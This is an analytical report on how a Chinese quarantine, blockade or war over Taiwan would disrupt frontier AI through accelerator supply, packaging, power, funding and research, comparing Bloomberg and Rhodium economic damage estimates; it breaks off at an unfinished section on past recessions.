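# How a blockade, a limited war or a long war over Taiwan would affect AI progress

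## How a war could reach frontier AI

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people, roughly 160 km off the coast of China. The Chinese government regards it as Chinese territory and wants unification, by force if necessary. Most of the world's advanced computer chips are made on the island, so its security affects artificial intelligence. "Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies train and run these models on accelerators, which are chips designed to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these accelerators, mostly in Taiwan.

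A conflict over Taiwan could therefore slow AI progress without anyone attacking an AI company. The size of the slowdown is less obvious, because a few weeks of ship inspections would cut off different things than a blockade or a war of several years would, and much of what frontier AI needs is far from Taiwan.

### The inputs of frontier AI

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) names data, algorithms and computing power as the building blocks of AI models. A war would do little to data, which companies already hold on their own machines. Computing power is more exposed, and it requires accelerators, electricity to run them and money to pay for both. Researchers use computing power to find better algorithms. The five inputs to track are therefore accelerators, electric power, money, researchers and algorithms.

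In a war, closing Taiwan's ports would cut the number of accelerators companies add to data centers in a given period (the inflow), but the accelerators already working there (the installed stock) would keep running.

Each accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had tens of gigawatts of power capacity, comparable to New York State's peak demand. A war would damage American power plants only if it reached the United States, through missiles or hacking. A war may also affect the power supply more slowly, since it would presumably end deliveries of electrical equipment from China. The American build-out depends heavily on this equipment, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, but a short trade-press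 item is thin evidence for such an important claim.

Chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown. Investors supply much of this money and can pull back within days, long before any data center runs short of chips. *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a 2026 Financial Times column carried by the Straits Times, predicted that any serious disruption of Taiwan's chip supply would stop the AI investment boom.

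Researchers and algorithms are the hardest inputs for a blockade to disrupt, because people can keep working and code is easy to copy. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given AI capability, would continue during a war, though probably more slowly, because researchers need scarce accelerators to test their ideas. A break between the United States and China would also cut off much exchange of people and ideas, since China has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* points out that economists' models of trade shocks often leave out such flows.

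### From wafer to data center

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a bare disc of silicon 12 inches across. TSMC builds the processor's circuits on the wafer layer by layer in a chip factory, or fab. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC labels each generation of its manufacturing processes with a size in nanometers (nm), and smaller sizes are newer. The leading accelerators of 2025 used its 3 nm and 5 nm families. One wafer yields dozens of processor dies.

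Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that testing the wafer and cutting it up takes another one to four weeks. The next step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a finished accelerator. TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the processor die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which makes the connections between them far denser and shorter than ordinary packaging can. Three foreign firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make the memory and ship it to TSMC. By the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of an accelerator's component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. The accelerator then goes into a server, and the server into a data center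 with its own networking, cooling and power supply.

Chip design happens mainly in the United States, much of the memory is Korean, and data centers are built where land and electricity are available. Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan. Packaging is the step with the fewest alternatives. TSMC has made 4 nm chips in Arizona since 2025, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that even these must go to Taiwan for packaging before they reach American customers. In late 2025 all of TSMC's plants for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, were in Taiwan, I-Connect007 reported. In October 2026 the company was still only evaluating advanced packaging in the United States, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. An American fab therefore offers limited protection against a blockade while its chips still need packaging in Taiwan. More American fabs are on the way, but 13 of the nearly 20 plants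 that TSMC has in development are in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

AI accelerators take months to produce. Epoch AI estimates that the processor die is fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Its more detailed methodology uses 10 weeks from finished wafer to shipment, with a range of 8 to 14. On either estimate, roughly two months' worth of accelerators is in packaging and testing at any moment, nearly all of it in Taiwan, and a closure would strand it there.

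Packaging also differs from fabrication in that AI companies have almost no other buyers to outbid if it runs short. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. The rest of the dies went into phones, PCs and other products, so if wafers run short, AI companies can outbid phone makers for them.

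That cushion was already shrinking in 2026. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes the technology giants competing for scarce 3 nm capacity.

### Taiwan's share: 62%, 92% or "over 90%"

Writers on a Taiwan conflict put the island's share of advanced chips anywhere from about 60% to over 90%. They're mostly counting different things.

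The 92% figure comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and the Boston Consulting Group. The study's summary page puts 92% of chip manufacturing capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea. Rhodium Group, a research firm, took the figure from there for its estimate of what a blockade would disrupt, and many others have repeated it since.

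Three years later, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), from the same two organizations, gave Taiwan 69% of capacity below 10 nm in 2022 and South Korea 31%. Some of that shift may be real growth at Samsung, but construction alone is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled South Korea's share, and classification probably accounts for part of it. A fab's place above or below the 10 nm line can depend on how its process is labeled. Tom's Hardware points out that the 2022 split leaves out Intel, whose "Intel 7" process still counted as 10 nm. The OECD warns that no consistent breakdown of capacity by process generation within each fab seems to exist, so any share of this kind is less certain than it looks.

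In a 2026 study of five possible futures for the Taiwan Strait, Bloomberg Economics estimated that the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) would fall by 62% if Taiwan's production became unavailable. The estimate used 2024 capacity data and drew partly on the work of Varadarajan and colleagues. PC Gamer's *Taiwan continues to dominate the semiconductor industry* cites a market researcher's similar figure of 61% for 2022, but that figure is for a different quantity and uses a 16 nm cutoff.

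Newspaper articles usually give the "more than 90 per cent" figure without specifying the year or the process nodes it covers. The Straits Times column, for instance, applies it to "leading-edge silicon chips" in general. The figure may be Taiwan's 2021 share, rounded, or it may be TSMC's share as a company, including its fabs abroad. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at 85% to 95% of capacity at 5 nm and below.

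For accelerators, Taiwan's share of production is over 90%. The 62% figure covers all advanced processors, including phone chips made in Korea. TSMC fabricates nearly all accelerators. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate supply chain inside China and accounted for roughly 6% of them in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. American AI companies don't use Huawei's chips, so their dependence on Taiwan is closer to 100% once packaging is counted. A blockade would stop almost all of the inflow of accelerators, whereas the 62% figure implies that more than a third would survive.

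Chipmaking capacity outside TSMC would help AI very little in the first months of a conflict, but it would matter in one that lasted long enough to redesign chips and build packaging lines. Companies other than TSMC have about a tenth of the capacity at 5 nm and below, and AI took only 12% of advanced dies in 2025, so on paper they could come close to making all the dies that AI needs. But a design for TSMC's process needs substantial rework before Samsung or Intel can manufacture it, and the dies would still need packaging.

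### Four kinds of conflict

The terms for these conflicts overlap in everyday use, and the Atlantic Council acknowledges that experts have no agreed term for Chinese coercion at sea. It uses "blockade" even for a scheme in which China's coast guard inspects merchant ships or diverts them to the mainland. Others distinguish such a scheme from a blockade, and the distinction matters for AI because ships that pass inspection still deliver chips.

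In a *quarantine*, China would inspect ships and aircraft and stop some of them, presenting this as law enforcement. Its coast guard would lead the operation. According to *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the aim would be to show that China controls access to the island. China could do this without sealing Taiwan off.

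A *blockade* is a military operation that stops most or all sea and air traffic to Taiwan. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* describes one carried out jointly by China's armed forces, with support from the coast guard and maritime militia. Rhodium Group assumes the extreme case, a halt to all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world.

A *limited war* is fighting that stays in the Western Pacific and ends within months, with no strikes on the American or Chinese mainland. Bloomberg Economics models a similar war, in which the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, neither the US nor China strikes the other's homeland, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. Its analysts think a few months is a plausible length, given the intensity of the fighting and limited American stockpiles, but they calculate the cost for a full year to keep it comparable with their other work. They say a real war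 could escalate beyond all of these assumptions.

A *protracted war* is fighting or an armed standoff that lasts longer than a year. Bloomberg Economics believes American intervention would make this more likely, because Taiwan could then hold out far longer than it could alone.

| Conflict | Duration | Geographic spread | Homeland damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Weeks, possibly longer | Waters and airspace around Taiwan | None |
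| Blockade | Months | Taiwan and the nearby sea lanes | None, or minor cyberattacks |
| Limited war | Months | Western Pacific, possibly including bases in Japan | No strikes on either mainland |
| Protracted war | More than a year | Western Pacific or wider | Anything from none to severe |

The table's columns cover disruptions to different inputs. How long a disruption lasts determines how much inflow is lost and whether companies have time to build replacements.

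Which suppliers are cut off besides Taiwan would depend on how far the war spreads. South Korea matters most because it makes memory chips. A war that closed Korean ports would delay accelerators even if TSMC had packaging lines somewhere safe. A rupture with China would affect an earlier stage of the supply chain, since most mining and refining of gallium, rare earths and many other critical minerals for chipmaking takes place there, as Varadarajan and colleagues note. Observer reported in October 2026 that TSMC had begun to look for equipment with fewer rare-earth components for this reason.

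Homeland damage means physical or cyber damage inside the United States, especially to power supply and data centers. It is the only one of the three that can put working accelerators out of use. It doesn't have to follow a long escalation. A cyberattack on the power grid could happen in the first week of a short war, while a blockade could last half a year without any damage inside the United States.

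### The pace of AI progress in late 2026

Delay here means how many months later a given AI capability arrives than it would have without the conflict. Each month of delay means more lost progress when the field is moving very fast, as it was in late 2026.

According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. Total capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which means it doubled every seven months and reached the equivalent of some 17 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to a report on the state of AI summarized by Taipei Times (2026). The two rates cover different periods and measure different things, so they needn't agree. At either rate, the industry adds as much computing power in well under a year as it had built up in all the years before.

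Packaging capacity gives a rough check on whether this continued through 2026. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. Using midpoints, growth slowed from 87% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. Performance per chip has risen by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and multiplying that by the 1.43 growth in capacity gives 2.3, or a doubling in ten months. This probably overstates growth a little, because larger chips each need more packaging capacity. Still, nine or ten months per doubling looks about right for late 2026. Supply was the limit. TSMC told investors in October that demand for CoWoS still exceeded what it could make, NOWnews reported.

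AI capability depends on algorithms as well as computing power, and algorithms continue to improve while the ports are shut. A nine-month stop in chip deliveries therefore doesn't have to delay AI progress by nine months.

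## What the published damage estimates measure

Estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion and a blockade about $2 trillion often appear together, but they measure different things. The war estimate is lost GDP, while the blockade estimate is the trade and company revenue that would be at risk. Both depend on how much of the chip supply would stop and for how long. AI companies would face the same shortage, but neither estimate measures AI progress.

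### How Bloomberg Economics arrives at $10.6 trillion

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of GDP. That is a bigger loss than the Covid pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09 caused. Taiwan would lose 40% of its GDP, South Korea 23%, Japan 14.7%, China 11%, the European Union 10.9% and the United States 6.6%.

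A blockade without a war would cost the world 5.3% of GDP, or about $5.9 trillion if world GDP is the same in both cases. Taiwan would lose 12.5%, China 8.9% and the United States 3.2%. The study also covers a milder case, in which clashes and tariffs increase but Taiwan's trade mostly continues. The milder case would cost the world 0.2%, and the analysts think this is the most likely of their five futures.

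Taiwan's 40% loss in a war is an assumption the analysts based on other modern conflicts. For the other countries, they modeled the effects of missing chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets.

The analysts started with the supply of chips. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones. In a war, they assume that China would also stop its own chip exports, which would remove another 32% of capacity for older types.

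Next they looked at the industries that use chips directly, such as electronics, machinery and cars. These produce 5.3% of the world's value added, almost $6 trillion a year. (An industry's value added is its sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs. That this share equals the blockade's cost is a coincidence.) The analysts then cut each industry's output roughly in line with its chip supply:

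| Scenario | Advanced electronics | Cars, home electronics and other users of older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade | −60% | −30% |
| War, outside China | −75% | −65% |
| War, inside China | −30% | −30% |

China's factories lose less in a war because they keep the chips that China no longer exports. The analysts used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how losses spread from one industry to another. For example, a car plant that stops production also stops buying metal.

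Less than half of the 9.6% loss comes directly from idle factories. If all chip-using industries lost 75% of their output, the direct loss would be 4% of world GDP. The model's direct loss must be lower, since China's factories and the users of older chips lose less than 75%. The rest of the 9.6% comes from spillovers, trade and markets.

### What happens to the chips that are left

The study's most important assumption is that output falls in line with chip supply, and it could be wrong in either direction. Under this assumption, manufacturers can go on making as many laptops as the remaining chips allow. But if every laptop contained one irreplaceable Taiwanese chip, losing that chip would stop all laptop production, however many other chips were available. Supply chain experts call such a part a "golden screw". When the analysts assumed instead that every chip-using industry would shut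 down completely, the estimated cost of a war rose to over 15% of world GDP. The loss could also be smaller than under the original assumption, because companies might have stockpiles or find ways to replace the missing parts.

Estimated losses for single products can differ widely from the average. In the same study, Bloomberg's industry researchers expect global smartphone sales to fall by as much as 80% in a war. For PCs they expect a revenue loss of only 30% to 40%, because Intel has more than 70% of the market for PC processors. They give no figure for AI accelerators, but over 90% of these come from Taiwan, so a cut of 60% or 75% probably understates the loss.

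The rule also leaves out who would get the remaining chips. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials had to imagine that Taiwan's chip exports had halved. They were confident that their economies would cope. The delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that Taiwan depends on the United States for military support, so the Americans would get all the chips. This is an anecdote from participants in a game, but it suggests that in a partial cutoff, American AI companies might keep more of their supply than the average TSMC customer, leaving less for buyers in Europe.

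### Trade and markets

For the trade channel, the analysts assume that a war ends all trade between the United States and China and that America's allies impose 50% tariffs on China. In a blockade, the United States and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, and the allies impose 25% tariffs on China. China retaliates in proportion in each case. The tariffs stand in for everything else governments might do, including financial sanctions, export bans and limits on investment.

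A war also reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. The analysts identified the trade that would suffer using a model of world shipping, which covers 1,380 ports and estimates how much of each country's trade passes through each one. They then estimated the exports each industry would lose, and from those the lost production. Where an industry faced both missing chips and lost exports, they counted only the larger loss, so that a car a factory could neither build nor ship wouldn't be counted twice.

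This method captures lost sales well, but it covers the loss of only one input, chips. The analysts say they left out Chinese critical minerals and magnets, and that American losses could therefore be larger. The estimate presumably also leaves out the loss of Chinese electrical equipment for American data centers.

The analysts estimate the financial channel with a statistical model of how shocks have spread between economies in the past. Its input is a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. The jump is two standard deviations for a blockade and five for a war, which they compare to the spike after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

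The estimated American loss seems small for a war between the world's two largest economies, and may be especially so now that so much of the stock market depends on AI. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026, whereas the top twenty had been worth $7.4 trillion two years earlier. The analysts accept that a stock market crash and a slump in AI investment could push the American loss above their estimate.

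### A one-year cost for conflicts of any length

The study estimates the damage from a full year of either a blockade or a war, although its analysts expect both to end much sooner. The war estimate is higher, at 9.6% against 5.3% for the blockade, because the model assumes a war would cut chip supply more, raise trade barriers higher, close ports and push markets down further. Both estimates cover the same length of time, so comparing them doesn't show what a longer conflict would cost.

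Dividing by time doesn't solve this, because losses wouldn't build up at a steady rate. A three-month blockade wouldn't necessarily cost a quarter of 5.3%, or about 1.3% of a year's GDP. Much of the factory damage would come after the first weeks, once manufacturers had used up their stocks of chips. Idle fabs could need months to restart exports after the blockade ended, so the shortage might easily outlast it. Financial markets would probably fall at the start and might recover before the chips returned.

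A one-year estimate also doesn't distinguish between idle fabs and destroyed ones. The analysts think some damage to fabs may be unavoidable in a war, because many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites. A fab that stands idle for twelve months costs the world as much in the first year as one that a missile destroys on the first day, and the estimate doesn't cover later years, when the costs would differ. This is a large omission for frontier AI, because only an intact fab can start making accelerators again.

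The war scenario includes no strikes on either homeland, so the American loss of 6.6% excludes damage to power plants and data centers. It therefore can't serve as an estimate for a war that reaches the United States. RAND's *War With China* (2016) distinguishes between short and long wars, but Bloomberg's figures can't be used to do so.

Bloomberg's figure for Taiwan under a blockade, a loss of 12.5%, also looks too low, because none of the three channels includes an energy shortage. Gas and coal, nearly all imported, generate 86% of the island's electricity, and its gas stocks reportedly cover less than two weeks of demand. A complete closure for a year would cause severe power cuts.

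The study describes a customs regime in which Chinese forces stop only some ships, but it doesn't estimate the damage this would cause. It estimates losses of 0.2% of world GDP from higher tensions and 5.3% from a complete cutoff, with nothing in between. The damage from a quarantine that delayed chips without stopping them would fall somewhere between those figures.

### The same war in three editions

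Bloomberg has published at least three sets of figures for a US-China war over Taiwan. The first, from January 2024, appears in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. The most recent figures, from June 2026, appear in Leonard's article and in *牽一髮動全身…台海戰爭衝擊全球經濟 歐盟首年恐損2兆美元*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

| GDP loss in a war | January 2024 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
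| World | 10.2% | 9.6% | over 8% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| South Korea | no figure | 23% | 16.1% |
| China | 16.7% | 11% | 8.6% |
| United States | 6.7% | 6.6% | 7.3% |

The blockade estimates barely changed between the first two editions. The estimated loss rose from 5% to 5.3% for the world, fell from 3.3% to 3.2% for the United States, and stayed at 8.9% for China.

The estimate of China's loss in a war fell a great deal between 2024 and 2026, most likely because the analysts changed their assumption about its chips. In 2024 they assumed that a war would cut production of advanced electronics by 85% and production in the other chip-using industries by 62%, including in China. In 2026 they assumed that China would keep its own chips, so its factories would lose only 30% of their output.

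Bloomberg also changed how it modeled trade. The 2024 edition used a World Trade Organization model that simulates how whole economies respond to tariffs, and supply chain data from 2018. The 2026 edition used the port-by-port method and data from 2022. Bloomberg doesn't break down how much each change contributed. The dollar cost rose from about $10 trillion to $10.6 trillion even though the percentage fell, because the world economy had grown.

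The June figures are harder to explain. In them, Germany loses about 14%, Italy 8.8%, Spain 7% and France 6.5%, and the European Union as a whole loses about $2 trillion. Leonard attributes Germany's loss partly to its dependence on Chinese rare earths. The February study left out critical minerals, so the analysts may have added them. That would fit the higher American figure, but an added cost wouldn't lower South Korea's loss from 23% to 16.1%. Some other assumption must have changed, and neither article identifies it.

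China's estimated loss from much the same war fell by almost half in less than two and a half years, while the American estimate stayed between 6.6% and 7.3%. Some of the change may reflect real shifts in trade and chip production, but much of it probably comes from modeling choices. Bloomberg's own analysts warned in 2024 that their assumptions drove the results and that the uncertainty was wide. The estimates are good enough to show that a war would be worse for the world economy than Covid, but not to support comparisons that depend on a percentage point or two.

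### Rhodium's two trillion dollars

Rhodium Group's December 2022 estimate is narrower, counting the economic activity that a complete blockade would put at risk on the first day. Its total of "well over two trillion dollars" has three main parts.

The first part of Rhodium's estimate is $565 billion of trade with Taiwan, made up of $373 billion of value added that other countries sell to Taiwan and $192 billion that Taiwan sells to them. It excludes electronics and cars because Rhodium counted them in the next part.

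The second and largest part is $1.6 trillion of revenue in industries that need Taiwanese chips. Rhodium assumed that the share of an industry's revenue at risk equals the share of its chips that TSMC makes. If TSMC made 70% of smartphone chips, for example, 70% of smartphone revenue would be at risk. This rule is close to Bloomberg's and has the same weakness. One missing chip can stop production of a whole product, while a company with spare stock may lose nothing for weeks.

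The third part is $270 billion of trade between China and the rest of the world. Banks lend exporters and importers money while goods are in transit, and these loans support up to a third of world trade. In the 2008 financial crisis, a shortage of such loans caused almost a fifth of the fall in trade. Rhodium expects banks to become at least as cautious about China in a Taiwan crisis as they were in 2008, even before any government imposed sanctions.

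Together the three parts come to $2.4 trillion. The total mixes value added with company revenue, so it can't be read as a share of GDP. Revenue includes the cost of parts that a company buys from others, so adding it up across a supply chain can count the same part more than once. Some of the activity at risk may also be delayed rather than lost, as when a customer waits three months to buy a car.

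The figures are also annual rates. At $2.4 trillion a year, or about $200 billion a month, a three-month blockade would directly interrupt around $600 billion of activity if nothing else changed. But Rhodium made no assumption about how long the blockade would last or how it would develop, and the calculation leaves out stockpiles and the time it takes to restart production.

Rhodium calls its total a minimum. The total excludes sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects, which the firm thinks would probably add trillions more. It also excludes the fall in the value of Chinese shares and bonds, of which foreigners held over $1 trillion inside China and another $775 billion through American stock exchanges. The estimate reflects the chip-using industries of 2022, before most of the current build-out of AI data centers.

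Other writers often omit these qualifications. Northern Trust's *Taiwan's Geoeconomic Weight* attributes to Rhodium an estimate of "global output losses of up to $2 trillion". Rhodium estimated the activity at risk, not lost output, and its figure was a minimum. The misquotation also makes a blockade look much less damaging than in Bloomberg's study, which puts the cost at about $5.9 trillion. Rhodium's and Bloomberg's estimates don't conflict, because Bloomberg includes spillovers, tariffs and a market shock, and Rhodium deliberately left such effects out.

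### Would sanctions come in time?

Rhodium examined the missing sanctions in a 2023 study with the Atlantic Council, *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*. It argues that sanctions on China would work only if a united group of countries accepted heavy costs. Those governments would be unlikely to agree to this quickly.

Bloomberg's blockade scenario assumes that America's allies impose tariffs of 25%, and its 2024 edition listed their cooperation in severe sanctions as a key assumption of the war scenario. If the allies hesitated, less trade would stop in the early months, but the chip shortage would be just as bad because it depends on whether ships can leave Taiwan. For AI companies, the main effect of slow sanctions would be that Chinese equipment and materials kept arriving for longer.

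Two Rhodium analysts have since looked at the timing more closely. Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a report for the German Marshall Fund, examine what two failed Chinese operations would cost China. One is a minor conflict that lasts several weeks, in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's ports and American warships escort merchant vessels through. The other is a major war of several months that ends with a Chinese withdrawal. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest wrote the chapter on the economy. (They also cite Rhodium's earlier work for a "cost" of at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion, but their text links to the blockade study and their endnote to the sanctions study. The range probably blends the two, and the blockade study at least didn't measure cost.)

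Wright and Vest mainly describe how costs would build up, and don't calculate a new total. They expect a minor conflict to do little damage at first. Typhoons regularly interrupt trade with Taiwan, and companies get by on their stocks of chips. Those stocks could last several weeks, probably longer than Taiwan could hold out against a blockade without outside help. Ships that normally use the Taiwan Strait could sail east of the island at a small extra fuel cost. The Chinese ports along the strait handle only about 5% of China's seaborne cargo.

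Large-scale sanctions probably wouldn't be a factor in such a short conflict. Wright and Vest doubt that sanctions could stop a blockade, because the effects would come long after Taiwan had lost its ability to resist.

They expect costs to jump once investors begin to think a full war is likely. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a rise in American interest rates, foreign investors went from putting a net $51 billion a year into Chinese shares and bonds to taking out $289 billion. Even in a minor conflict, tens of billions of dollars could leave China every week during intense fighting. Prices might return to normal quickly if the fighting stopped, but companies would change their plans more slowly, and some would go on moving production out of China and Taiwan for years.

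Wright and Vest expect an escalating major war to bring an almost complete embargo on trade with China and sanctions on its financial system. These measures are harsher than the 50% tariffs by American allies in Bloomberg's scenario. The world economy would split into a group around the United States, a smaller one around China and a group of countries trying to trade with both. Wright and Vest call the cost catastrophic but do not estimate it.

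The two specialists' account is a judgment about events that have never happened, and it is mostly about China. But it is probably right that the costs would arrive at different times, since stocks of chips last for weeks and investors can sell within hours. A conflict of a few weeks could therefore cut AI funding without causing a real shortage of accelerators, while a blockade of several months would cut funding and cause a shortage. An annual GDP figure doesn't show which of these effects would occur.

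### The estimates compared

| Source | Conflict | Length | What it measures | Figure | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Higher tensions, no closure | First year | Lost world GDP | 0.2% | Any large cut in chip supply |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Full blockade | One year, though the analysts expect less | Lost world GDP | 5.3% | Partial closures, Taiwan's energy shortage, later years |
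| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | US-China war | One year, though the analysts expect a few months | Lost world GDP | 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion | Homeland damage, critical minerals, later years |
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024, in The Day | US-China war | No stated length | Lost world GDP | 10.2%, or about $10 trillion | Any separate estimate for a shorter or longer war |
| Bloomberg Economics, June 2026, in Leonard | US-China war | First year | Lost world GDP | Over 8% | Reasons for the change since February |
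| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Full blockade | None assumed; annual rate | Trade and revenue at risk | Well over $2 trillion | Sanctions, escalation, knock-on effects |
| Wright and Vest, 2025 | Brief quarantine with skirmishes | Several weeks | Costs to China, in words | No total | Most effects outside China |
| Wright and Vest, 2025 | Failed invasion | Several months | Costs to China, in words | No total | Most effects outside China |

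## Why a fall in GDP says little about frontier AI

GDP is a poor guide to how much a war would delay AI, because it is the combined value added of all a country's industries and frontier AI is a small part of that. In a Taiwan conflict, GDP could fall mainly because factories lacked chips for cars and phones, while AI companies' computing power fell by far more or far less. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) similarly argues that GDP is an overrated guide to when powerful AI will arrive, since AI could become dangerous before economic growth speeds up.

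### Cars and phones outweigh accelerators

When a missing chip worth a few dollars holds up production of a $40,000 car, the loss to GDP depends on the car's value added, not on how advanced the chip is. Bloomberg Economics' examples of losses in a crisis are mostly consumer goods, which aren't needed to train AI models. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, and BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen could together lose up to 1.9 million vehicles in 2026.

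While phone factories stood idle and GDP fell, a data center in Texas could go on training models with the accelerators it already had.

AI companies could also outbid most other buyers for the remaining chips, and in 2026 they were already drawing resources away from other industries. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, after falling for decades before the AI boom. In parts of the United States, other businesses couldn't find construction workers. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers grew at a 37.4% rate that quarter while home building shrank by 3.3%.

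Governments can also decide who gets scarce goods. The Defense Production Act lets the American president make companies fill some orders before others, and the government used it for ventilators in 2020. The government could use it to prioritize AI data centers, but could just as well prioritize missiles or medical equipment. High prices and government orders help only if someone can still make and package the chips, so they would matter most in a quarantine or a partial closure.

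A first-year GDP figure also misses much of the damage to AI, which comes later. A car that a factory fails to build in March lowers that year's GDP, but an accelerator that fails to arrive in March leaves a data center short of chips in the summer and may lead to a weaker model the year after. Meanwhile, builders may keep working on the next data center, which adds to GDP even if the finished building stands empty.

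### AI spending and American GDP in 2026

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment in the United States at $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8% of GDP, rising to 2.5% in 2027. Goldman's economists started with the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, before the boom, and what they spend abroad, then added other firms' AI investment.

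Other estimates range from less than half of that share to almost double. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates about 0.8% for the first quarter, counting data center construction, networking equipment and companies' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Part of the gap is due to timing. Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that worldwide spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose from about $133 billion in the first quarter to $210 billion in the third. *America's $1T AI Gamble* (Apricitas Economics) gives 3.5% of GDP, but this includes all investment in data centers, computers and software, much of which has little to do with frontier AI.

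American GDP is about $32 trillion, based on Goldman's figures. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the United States 3.2% of GDP, or about $1 trillion, which is more than the country's AI investment for the year.

Stopping all accelerator deliveries would reduce GDP by less than these shares suggest, because the United States imports most of its accelerators. Statisticians count the purchase of an imported chip as investment, then subtract the same amount as an import. If a blockade stopped American companies from buying $300 billion of imported accelerators and servers as planned, investment and imports would both fall by $300 billion, so the direct effect on GDP would be zero.

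High AI investment can also add little to GDP growth. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as AI investment added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025 (Tom's Guide, *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*). Much of the money adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead.

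Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disagrees, estimating that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025, and that the figure would have been 0.6 if official statistics had measured the investment fully. Even these figures are small next to 3.2%, though a blockade would also cause indirect losses, for instance if construction stopped or share prices fell.

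### The same fall in GDP, with and without chips

A blockade and an ordinary recession could each cost the United States about 3% of GDP in a year but affect AI very differently. At the growth rates of late 2026, the world's AI computing power would multiply by 2.5 to 3.3 in a normal year. If a blockade stopped all new accelerators from arriving for a year, AI companies would end it with 30% to 40% of the computing power they would otherwise have had. If a recession instead led them to buy a fifth less new computing power, they would end the year with 86% to 88%.

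| One year of | New accelerators, compared with normal | Computing power at the end, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Full blockade | Almost none | 30–40% |
| Mild cut in purchases | 80% | 86–88% |
| Severe cut in purchases | One-third | 54–60% |

These figures are rough because they leave out accelerators that break down or were already on their way, and they count all of a normal year's growth as coming from new chips. Correcting for this would not close the gap between a blockade and a mild cut, which is far too large. A severe cut, however, does more than half as much damage as a blockade, even with every port open. Whether companies would cut that deeply in a recession depends on why the economy is shrinking, as the last two American recessions show.

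### The recessions of 2008–09 and 2020

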